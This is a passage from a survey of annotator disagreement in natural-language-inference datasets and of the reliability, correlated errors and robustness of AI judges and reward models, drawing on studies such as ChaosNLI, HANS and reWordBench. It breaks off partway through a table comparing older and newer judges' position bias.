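SNLI and MultiNLI settled disagreements by majority vote. This makes sense if each vote is the true label plus random noise, which averages out, but less sense if readers form two groups that consistently disagree.

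*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) was designed to tell these cases apart. The researchers took 100 pairs from each of five entailment datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE set, and showed each pair to 50 people. People moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. After removing unreliable raters and unclear pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

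For every pair, they held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One assumed a single bell curve, as random noise around one true answer would produce. The other could use several curves if the ratings formed clusters. They checked which model better predicted the held-back ratings. A single curve was enough for most pairs, but about 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. The clusters helped predict the held-back ratings, so they weren't quirks of the sample.

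In one of these pairs, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, about whether "confess that" implies that the confession is true. In both cases, neither side has obviously misread the sentence.

People disagreed more when they had more context, because they had more to interpret differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this on a separate set of items, showing people single words, full sentences or whole paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase, but tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than group them into clusters. The evidence of separate clusters also grew between words and sentences, then stayed about the same for paragraphs.

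### One hundred labels for each item

A year later, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, returned to the usual three labels and collected 100 new votes on each item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 development items from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. It also has 1,532 items from AlphaNLI, a test in which people choose the more plausible explanation of a short story.

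The researchers used easy items to detect careless workers, because unusual votes were what they wanted to study and so couldn't be treated as a sign of carelessness. More than 95% of an earlier group had agreed on each easy item. Workers had to get five of these items right before starting, and about a tenth of their later items were hidden checks of the same kind. Anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% could not continue.

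In one SNLI item, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Of 100 annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 neutral. Gliding down slowly with a parachute could be called falling to safety, but "to safety" may also suggest an escape from danger that the premise doesn't mention. SNLI's official label is entailment, by three votes to two.

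The new annotators largely agreed on another item that had looked just as disputed in SNLI. In the premise, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was again three to two for entailment, but 93 of the new annotators chose neutral. If only 7% of readers choose entailment, a majority of five independent voters would choose it about 0.3% of the time. But SNLI counted the writer's intended label as one of the five votes, so only two of the four other annotators had to agree with it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.93⁴ − 4 × 0.07 × 0.93³, or about 2.7%. Counting the writer's vote therefore made this kind of error roughly nine times as likely.

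The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MultiNLI items. These were the most disputed items, so the changes affect only 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MultiNLI one, but that still matters when leading models differ by a point or less. Models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least.

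To see whether the splits were stable, Nie and colleagues had another 100 people label 200 items from each set. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions of votes and 1 means no overlap, the two groups' votes were 0.06 apart on SNLI and 0.07 on MultiNLI. The closest models' label probabilities were 0.22 away from the human votes on SNLI and 0.31 on MultiNLI.

The match between the groups shows that a 50-50 split is a lasting property of an item, but it doesn't explain the split. Half the readers might firmly hold each view, or every reader might be unsure and pick at random. The slider study helps distinguish these cases, because unsure readers would tend to leave the slider near the middle instead of forming two clusters.

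### People who prefer different answers

People have even more room to disagree when they choose between chatbot answers, because they can weigh accuracy, length and tone differently. If part of this disagreement comes from stable differences between people, knowing who voted should help predict the vote, much as the writer's ID helped BERT.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators and conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, a widely used collection of preference pairs. The annotators made 4,200 judgments, choosing answer A, answer B or neutral. A language model then used one to eight of an annotator's past judgments to predict that person's verdicts on new pairs. In some conditions it also received a log of how the annotator had used the interface, or a transcript of them explaining their decisions afterwards.

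The best setup predicted individual verdicts 9.9 percentage points more accurately than the same kind of judge without personal examples. This was the largest gain among many combinations of model and prompt, so a typical gain would be smaller. People's explanations helped most, while the interface logs often made the predictions worse. The result still suggests that some of a judge's apparent errors are predictable differences between its standards and those of the person who provided the label.

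Each annotator's tendency to call a tie was particularly stable across tasks. Among annotators who worked on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the rates of ties on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.73. A benchmark that forces annotators to choose between two answers hides this tendency and turns some ties into arbitrary labels.

The effect can be large when each item has only one annotator. Mikhailov and colleagues translated the same 20 instructions into six languages and collected answers from mostly the same models in each. One person labelled each pair of answers, and another reviewed it. On naturalness, the annotators recorded ties for 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. On truthfulness, the figures ranged from 28.0% for Yoruba to 98.8% for Spanish. The small teams probably used the tie option differently. The models may write better in some languages than in others,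 but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

How often annotators choose ties also affects how good the judges look. The judges chose ties far less often than people did, and they agreed with people most in Hindi, where annotators rarely chose ties for naturalness or overall quality. Someone looking only at the scores might conclude that the judges were especially good at Hindi.

### Labelling mistakes

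The labels on a disputed item can also include plain mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separated these from honest disagreement by asking annotators to check their own work. Four people labelled 500 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item several labels, but had to explain each one in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being shown who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

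In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. In the first round, the annotators' choices covered all three labels. On reflection, everyone rejected entailment, including the person who had chosen it. The person who had chosen contradiction also changed their mind, although two of the others thought the explanation for it was reasonable. Only neutral was kept, because the maximum price can't be inferred from the minimum.

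Of the 500 items, 188 (37.6%) had at least one label that was an error. The items came from a set chosen for disagreement, so the rate for MultiNLI as a whole should be much lower. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Errors therefore explained some of the disagreement, but many items still had more than one label that someone was prepared to defend.

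Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to describe these sources of variation together. In their basic model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t is

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ,

where μ is the true label, β is error caused by the item itself, ρ is the annotator's usual tendency, and σ is a slip on that occasion, from tiredness for example. They found evidence of each kind of error in the VariErr data. The formula also shows what extra votes can achieve. Averaging over many annotators shrinks the contributions of ρ and σ, but β is the same for everyone and doesn't shrink. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" stays ambiguous however many people read it. For tasks where people have legitimately different standards, Chew and colleagues extend the model so that the true label itself can differ between annotators.

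Researchers who audit judge benchmarks usually rely on language models to find suspicious labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses the answers of 114 models to look for such labels in seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. An item that strong models miss more often than weak ones may have the wrong label. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land traces the errors to mechanical labelling rules, ambiguous items and mistakes copied from older datasets. Copied mistakes are a particular risk for judge benchmarks because so many reuse material from earlier tests.

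The HH dataset shows how much an error count can depend on the auditor. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in its test set as suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of these labels to be wrong. At least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. The estimated error rate among the flagged pairs thus ranges from 8% to 42%. Some of the 191 labels may reflect the annotator's different priorities rather than mistakes, as the personal differences on HH suggest.

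On the 191 pairs, three smaller models also disagreed with the human label 73 to 83% of the time. If the labels are wrong, the benchmark penalises these models for being right. But the auditors and the smaller models are all language models, and they could share a preference that most people don't have.

### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

A common way to deal with unreliable judges is to take a majority vote among several, which works well if their mistakes are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this assumption on an entailment benchmark and a benchmark for AI judges, using nine judges from seven model families. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of ChaosNLI's three parts, where the correct label was the majority of 100 human votes. They also picked the better answer in each of 1,000 RewardBench pairs.

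For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct verdict, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. On the MultiNLI items, the average correlation r was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes. If k votes each have variance s² and any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average of n independent votes has variance s² / n. Setting these equal gives

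n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With nine judges, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. The panel would be worth nine votes if r were 0 and one vote if r were 1. Adding judges with the same average correlation helps very little, because n cannot exceed 1 / r, or about 2.6. On RewardBench, where r was 0.44, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

| Items | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
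|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

In a simulation where the judges kept their individual accuracies but made independent errors, the panel scored about 94% on MultiNLI. The actual judges were wrong on 9.1% of the MultiNLI items on which all nine agreed. Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation, since pairs from the same family were on average only 0.05 more correlated than pairs from different families. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60).

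A panel can still be useful, because nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. Kohli notes that earlier work in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. Mikhailov and colleagues similarly found that, in their multilingual set, the majority vote of their five best judges was slightly less accurate than the best of the five, and that all five agreed with each other but not with the human annotator on 8.9% of comparisons.

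The formula also applies to the two models that labelled RewardBench 2's factuality domain. The closest pair in Kohli's study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a correlation of 0.588 on MultiNLI. Two judges with that correlation count as 2 / 1.588, or about 1.3 votes, so their agreement on a label is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. Kohli chose the original RewardBench because testing GPT-4o or Claude against labels they helped produce would be circular.

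Wrong labels can make judges' errors look correlated even if the judges share no flaw. When a label is wrong, the judges that pick the better answer are all marked as mistaken. Suppose nine judges each identify the better answer 95% of the time, independently, but 3% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. Each judge is then marked as mistaken on 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95, or 7.7%, of the items. Any two judges are both marked as mistaken on 0.97 × 0.05² + 0.03 × 0.95², or about 2.95%, of the items, which gives a correlation of 0.33. The nine independent judges would then appear to be worth only about 2.5 votes.

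Wrong labels can't fully explain the RewardBench results, though. In this example the panel would score about 97%, well above any of its members, but the real panel scored below its best judge. Disputed items don't fully explain the entailment results either. On 179 MultiNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

### The ceiling that disputed labels set

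If the label on some items is essentially a coin-flip, no judge can expect a perfect score. Let d be the share of such items in a set of two-answer pairs. A judge that gets everything else right will match half of the coin-flips on average, so its expected accuracy is

(1 − d) + d / 2 = 1 − d / 2.

A perfect judge would score 95% on a benchmark where a tenth of the labels were decided by coin-flip, because it would match half of those labels by chance. It would score only 90% if that tenth were wrong instead, because it would lose every mislabelled item.

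Most disputed items still have a majority answer. If 70% of people prefer answer A and the label comes from one randomly chosen person, a judge does best by always picking A, which matches the label 70% of the time. The highest accuracy a judge can expect on the whole set is therefore the average size of the majority. Collecting more votes per pair raises that limit, because the label then almost always follows the majority, but it doesn't make the minority wrong.

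A judge can score above the ceiling by luck. In a set of 1,000 pairs with 100 coin-flips, the standard deviation of a perfect judge's score is √(100 × 0.25) = 5 items, or half a point, so a score of 96% would be unusual but possible. A judge can also score above it if the same few people labelled the training and test data. A reward model could then learn how they tend to decide disputed pairs, just as BERT learned how particular people wrote. This would raise its score without making its verdicts more useful to anyone else.

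The usual reply is that judge benchmarks can avoid these problems by basing labels on correctness. If one answer to a sum is right and the other is wrong, the label doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Malik and colleagues chose accuracy-based tests for RewardBench 2 partly because preference labels are subjective, and JudgeBench and the checkable half of PPE also base their labels on correctness. This deals well with honest disagreement in maths, code and many factual questions, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the labels.

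But many requests to a chatbot have no correct answer to check. Nobody can run a program to find out which of two condolence letters is kinder or which of two short stories is better, and reasonable people disagree about which borderline requests a model should refuse. Even when the facts can be checked, one correct answer can be clearer than another. A benchmark limited to checkable pairs leaves out these judgments, although developers still use reward models to make them.

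For such cases, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommended keeping the full spread of votes as the label, as did Nie and colleagues. A reward model is well suited to this because the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A, the ideal gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, and a model that gives A a three-point lead is overconfident even though it picked the majority's choice. The main obstacle is the cost of collecting many votes on each pair. PPE's Arena pairs have only one.

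## High accuracy and failure on altered examples

In 2018 and 2019, researchers found that entailment models with high accuracy on the standard test set, the score people quote to compare models, often failed on slightly altered examples. Reward models and prompted judges have since shown similar weaknesses. In both fields, it is harder to tell how much a failure by one generation of models reveals about the next.

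### Two ways to test robustness

Robustness is a model's ability to keep the right verdict when an example changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Researchers can test it by altering existing items, for instance with typos or paraphrases, and comparing accuracy before and after. They can also build a challenge set, a collection of new items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Altered items can show that a model is fragile without showing why. A challenge set tests whether the model relies on a particular shortcut, but researchers can only build one for a shortcut they have thought of.

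A drop in accuracy can understate how fragile a judge is. Suppose a judge gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right. After the alteration, it gets 100 of those 800 wrong and 100 of the other 200 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, although a fifth of its verdicts have changed.

A judge that always picks the first answer will never react to a typo, so stability alone is also not enough. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library for testing AI judges, therefore makes both edits that keep the meaning, which should leave the judge's scores the same, and edits that alter it, which should change the scores.

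### Stress tests for entailment models

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first sorted the mistakes of a leading MultiNLI model. They attributed 29% to word overlap, because the model tended to call a pair entailed if the sentences shared many words and neutral if they shared few. Another 13% involved words such as "no" and "not", and 26% had no obvious cause. They then wrote programs that produced thousands of new items to test these weaknesses.

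Several of the tests add a phrase that is true in every situation, so entailed, contradictory and neutral pairs all keep their labels. For example, if a premise entails a hypothesis, it also entails the hypothesis followed by "and true is true". The negation test adds "and false is not true" to introduce a "not". Other tests misspell words or require a specific skill, such as recognising that "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story" contradict each other. Max Glockner and two colleagues also tested word knowledge with single-word swaps in 2018.

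The table shows the two models that scored highest on MultiNLI's matched genres. Guessing would score 33%.

| Test | Highest scorer | Second highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI items | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Word overlap | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| Negation | 39.5% | 52.4% |
| Longer premise | 48.2% | 63.7% |
| Spelling errors | 51.1% | 68.3% |
| Antonyms | 15.1% | 11.6% |
| Numbers | 21.2% | 30.3% |

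The leader was half a point ahead on the original items and 11 to 17 points behind on the overlap, negation, length and spelling tests. It came last of six models on three of those four tests. This comparison is a little unfair, because the tests target mistakes that this model had made. But the other five models lost accuracy too.

The alterations don't seem to have made the items much harder for people. Annotators agreed with the official label on 91% of the word-overlap items they checked and 85% of the items with longer premises, which is similar to agreement on ordinary MultiNLI items. The antonym test is good at exposing models that treat similar sentences as entailed. But a high score wouldn't prove that a model understands antonyms, because every item is labeled "contradiction" and a model that always gave that answer would score 100%.

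A model may fail a stress test because it lacks an ability or only because its training never required it. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) separates these possibilities by training models further on a few stress-test examples. For two entailment models, this closed the gap between accuracy on the original data and on the word overlap and negation tests, so the models could handle the phrases these tests add once they had seen some examples. It made little difference on spelling errors and longer premises. On numbers, it closed the gap, but accuracy on the original data fell.

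### HANS and three rules of thumb

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned three rules of thumb that each work on most of the training data. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, and each rule gives the right answer on only half of its pairs.

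| Rule: the premise entails any... | Example where the rule fails | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypothesis made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| unbroken string of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| complete grammatical unit within it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

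BERT, then a leading model, had scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS it averaged 55%, where guessing would score 50%. It labeled nearly every pair as entailed, as a model following the three rules would, so it got most of the entailed pairs right and most of the others wrong. It failed every item in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

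MultiNLI's test set could hardly have revealed this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the word-overlap rule and 261 that break it, out of about 393,000. If the test set has similar proportions, a model that follows the rule loses almost no accuracy.

The difficulty of HANS alone doesn't explain why BERT's mistakes were almost all of one kind. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, although three people with a background in linguistics averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%).

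The failure seems to come more from the training data than from BERT's design. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new training examples with the same structures as HANS, BERT's HANS score rose to nearly 100% and its MultiNLI accuracy stayed the same. To see whether BERT had only memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some sentence types left out. BERT then scored 84% on one unseen type of relative clause but 0% on non-entailed passives. On comparisons from a different dataset, the extra training raised its score on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog") but only from 26% to 33% for longer ones. BERT therefore relied less on the rules in some kinds of sentence but still used them in others.

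### Bowman's warning about old failures

Samuel Bowman, who helped create SNLI and MultiNLI, argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers often draw the wrong lesson from results like these by presenting the failures of old models as limits of current ones. In his main example, a 2017 experiment, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage in SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions about a passage.

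| Model | Original passages | With a distracting sentence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 42 |
| BERT (2018) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| XLNet (2019) | 89 | 69 | 20 |

The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which give credit for partly correct answers. The loss fell by more than half in two years, mostly between 2017 and 2018, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current" systems.

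Part of the problem is that studies of models' weaknesses take time. In a random sample of ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained models, Bowman found none that tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT. A literature review would therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. The difference between old and new models can be large. On one small test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

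Bowman accepts that hype is also a problem, but thinks understating what models can do is more dangerous than it looks. If researchers insist that a system doesn't work and its operator can see that it does, the operator has less reason to believe them when they warn that it is biased. Understatement also leaves society less time to prepare for more capable systems.

This is a good objection to using HANS as evidence about today's models. But HANS still showed that a model could score 84% on MultiNLI while following rules that fail on simple sentences. That finding matters more for the comparison with judge benchmarks, because it concerns the failures that a high score can hide.

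Recent HANS results for small or conventionally trained models are still poor. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned baseline models labeled 94.7% of HANS items as entailed. Only half of the items are entailed, so such a model can't score above 55.3%. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a very small general model. The leading models of 2026 don't seem to have public HANS scores.

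Results on other tests suggest that strong models would do much better. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), models judged whether conclusions followed from their premises, regardless of believability. Six models scored above 95%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6%. The answers of two small Llama models matched believability more often than validity, so these models may have used plausibility as a shortcut. Like HANS, the test measures whether models can judge what follows from the sentences, but it doesn't use HANS's word-overlap traps.

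*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and damages the items so badly that a model should fail. Without nouns, most MultiNLI pairs lose much of what a reader needs, so a model that still does well may be using clues or remembering the items. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, kept 72% of its above-chance performance, while GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. The prompted models therefore seem to depend less on MultiNLI's clues, as expected, since developers didn't train them specifically for the task. But on RTE items, RoBERTa kept only 19%, less than GPT-4o (48%) or DeepSeek (37%).

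### reWordBench and the ranking of reward models

Wu and colleagues applied the stress-test method to reward models. Their benchmark, reWordBench, alters pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways, one of which comes directly from Naik and colleagues. Some alterations are mild, such as paraphrases, typos, spaces around punctuation, or a translation into Spanish and back. Others are adversarial and surround the text with misleading material. A few apply to only one subject, such as shortening the variable names in a program.

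Some of these changes make an answer slightly worse, so a reward model may reasonably score it lower. Wu and colleagues therefore look mainly at the ranking. If both answers get the same typos, the better answer should still score higher.

The tests covered seven leading reward models that output a score, three that generate text, and GPT-4o. All types of model lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%. Of the seven scoring models, the best on RewardBench was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 alterations. That is a serious problem for anyone choosing a model from the leaderboard, but the original ranking was still somewhat informative. The leader kept first place after ten alterations, compared with about four expected if the alterations had shuffled the seven models at random.

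Fragility is a particular risk in a reward model, because a developer who trains a chatbot against it is in effect searching for answers that score highly, and that search can find the reward model's mistakes. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For an answer with human rating s, the model's score r, and its score r′ for the paraphrase, the training penalty is

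(r − s)² + α(r − r′)².

The first term penalizes inaccurate scores, and the second penalizes scores that change with the wording. The constant α is the weight on the second term and was usually 10.

| RewardBench section | Original pairs, usual training | Original pairs, with penalty | Altered pairs, usual training | Altered pairs, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
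| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the accuracy lost to alterations fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points, which Wu and colleagues present as cutting the loss roughly in half. More than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point drop in accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3.6 points but was still not far above guessing. In the safety section, the loss also shrank, but the new model was less accurate on both original and altered pairs.

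More encouragingly, training on paraphrases also helped with quite different alterations. On one adversarial alteration, the usual model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%, while the accuracy of the model trained with the strongest penalty fell only from 80.2% to 72.0%. The more robust model was also more useful for choosing answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers or supplied training examples, the robust model's results won up to 59% of comparisons, although language models judged those comparisons.

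### Changes of style

RM-Bench's hard comparisons pair a correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one, and they work as a challenge set inside an ordinary benchmark. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, even leading reward models averaged below 50% on them. In 2026, the 21 prompted judges in *JudgeProfile* averaged 65.1% on pairs of this kind.

Those figures aren't a clean measure of progress, because the early one is for reward models and the later one is for prompted judges on only one of the three hard combinations. A judge could also improve on these pairs by acquiring the opposite bias. To rule that out, one would check that its accuracy hadn't fallen on the easy comparisons, where the right answer is the more elaborate one.

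Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, used RM-Bench's pairs to look for damage that accuracy doesn't register. A reward model may still prefer the right answer after a change but by a smaller margin. They converted each margin into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and recorded how much it fell, dᵢ, for each pair i. The size of the effect is

mean(dᵢ) / standard deviation(dᵢ).

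If confidence falls by 5 percentage points on average and the falls have a standard deviation of 20, the effect is 5/20, or 0.25. To check whether the average fall could be due to chance, the method randomly reverses the signs of the dᵢ many times and counts how often the resulting effect is at least as large as the observed one.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change, five to the prompt and five to the answers. On the chat pairs, more than four in five models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence under at least one change. Translating the answers into another language affected 22 models and replacing words with synonyms affected 20, while adding spaces around the prompt's punctuation affected only three. They conclude that many reward models rely more on particular wordings than on meaning.

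That may be partly right, but the chat pairs are poorly suited to testing it. Many of the wrong answers differ from the right ones by a single planted error, such as "entanglement" for "superposition". A synonym or a loose translation could obscure that difference, and a good judge should then be less confident.

Confidence held up better on maths and code than on chat and safety, which Zang and colleagues describe as robustness in objective domains. But in reWordBench, the reasoning section had the largest losses. The alterations differ, and some of reWordBench's were aimed at maths and code. The reward models' confidence on RM-Bench's maths and code pairs may also have been low from the start, so it had little room to fall.

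Zang and colleagues also trained chatbots with ten of the reward models, in both clean and altered conditions. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the chatbot trained in altered conditions did against the one trained in clean conditions (a rank correlation of −0.88). But they had picked five robust models and five fragile ones, and leaving out the models in between tends to make a correlation look stronger.

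### Judges of computer code

Code should be a favourable case for judges, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. For *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 5,352 pairs in which a judge must pick the working program, the successful repair or the correct test case without running any code. They showed each pair to 26 judges in both orders.

For some judges, accuracy differed by as much as 14 points depending on whether the right answer came first or second. In a simple model, a judge always picks the second answer on a share s of pairs and judges the rest on their merits, with accuracy a. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)a when the right answer is second and (1 − s)a when it is first, so the difference is s. In this model, a 14-point difference means that position decides about one pair in seven.

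How much this lowers a judge's score depends on the benchmark's scoring rules. CodeJudgeBench averages accuracy over the two orders, so if a is 80%, the judge scores 75.8%. JudgeBench counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, so the same judge would score 68.8% there.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the second answer in all three tasks, while Qwen3-32B favoured the first answer in one task and the second in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the steadiest. But every judge was better at judging some models' code than others', even after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for how hard each model's code was to judge. QwQ-32B, for instance, did relatively well on Claude's programs and RM-R1-32B on Gemini's. Judges may be reacting partly to coding style. Most also did slightly worse when the researchers removed the programs' comments, although comments can legitimately help a reader find a mistake.

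The 2026 version of the paper adds tests with renamed variables and misleading comments, and Jiang and colleagues report that all the models were unstable. Asking a judge to work more carefully doesn't necessarily fix this, since Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that superficial differences still swayed judges that had to write test cases before scoring. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews earlier work and calls AI judging of code promising but fragile, because verdicts also depend on the model and the wording of its instructions.

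### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In the broadest recent study, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 prompted judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They argue that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, and prefer Cohen's kappa. Kappa applies the chance correction from the first section, but calculates the chance level from how often the judge and the human raters each use each label.

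On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps, which averaged 39 points, to chance agreement, but chance can't fully explain them. With three equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, and a kappa of 0.51 would correspond to raw agreement of about 67%. The 84.9% probably leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa includes them. GPT-4's agreement in 2023 fell from 85% to 66% when Zheng and colleagues counted ties. Ties therefore probably account for about half of Gemini's gap, and chance for the rest.

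The ranking of judges varied a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Some of these moves mean little because many MT-Bench scores are very close. MT-Bench also measures agreement with people's preferences, while JudgeBench measures whether a judge finds the correct answer, so a judge can be better at one than the other without being fragile.

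Order effects are harder to excuse. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with agreement between runs of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. A developer who checked only whether it gave the same verdict twice would have thought it excellent. Length had almost no effect on any judge's verdicts, at least with the one set of instructions the study used.

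Norman and colleagues wrote down seven predictions before testing the newest models.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement on MT-Bench is far above kappa even for the newest judges | Held for all ten |
| Three reasoning models have a position bias below 5 points | Held for one (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| At least one judge moves three or more places between benchmarks | Held, with a largest move of 15 |
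| Kappas on MT-Bench span no more than 5 points | Failed (13.5 overall, 6.5 in the top ten) |
| Kappas on RewardBench are close to zero | Failed (0.62 to 0.90) |
| Swapping the answers changes verdicts at least 1.5 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench | Held for 7 of 16 judges by the paper's count, and 10 of 17 in its full results |
| At least one judge is very repeatable but has a position bias above 10 points | Held for two (Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

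Three predictions held, two held for some judges and two failed, although the paper counts one of the failures, about the span of kappas, as partly confirmed. The successes are less impressive than they look because the researchers made the predictions after five of the study's seven phases, and the judges that best fit the third and last predictions were among those they had already tested. The RewardBench prediction failed because the usual set-up put every better answer first, which automatically makes kappa zero. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order.

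The researchers also switched off or limited reasoning in the models that support it, so that all the judges would be comparable. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had position biases of 8 and 9 points under those conditions, and might do better with full reasoning.

Information about an answer's source can sway a judge, just as the answer's position can. In the story-constraint experiment in the previous section, a false label naming the judge as the author was enough to raise a score. Reading the judge's reasons is a poor way to detect this, because praise for clarity or originality would look the same whether or not the label had affected the verdict. A more reliable check is to repeat the comparison without the label and see whether the verdict changes.

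### Whether newer judges are closing the gap

The best evidence on this comes from pairs of related models in Norman and colleagues' results. The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

| Older judge → newer judge | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) → GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 38.0% → 19.6% | 12.7% → 13.7% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) → GPT-5.4 (2026) | 18.1% → 10.5% | 7.8% → 11.4% |
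| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) → Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 14.6% → 8.5% | 7.4% → 4.1% |

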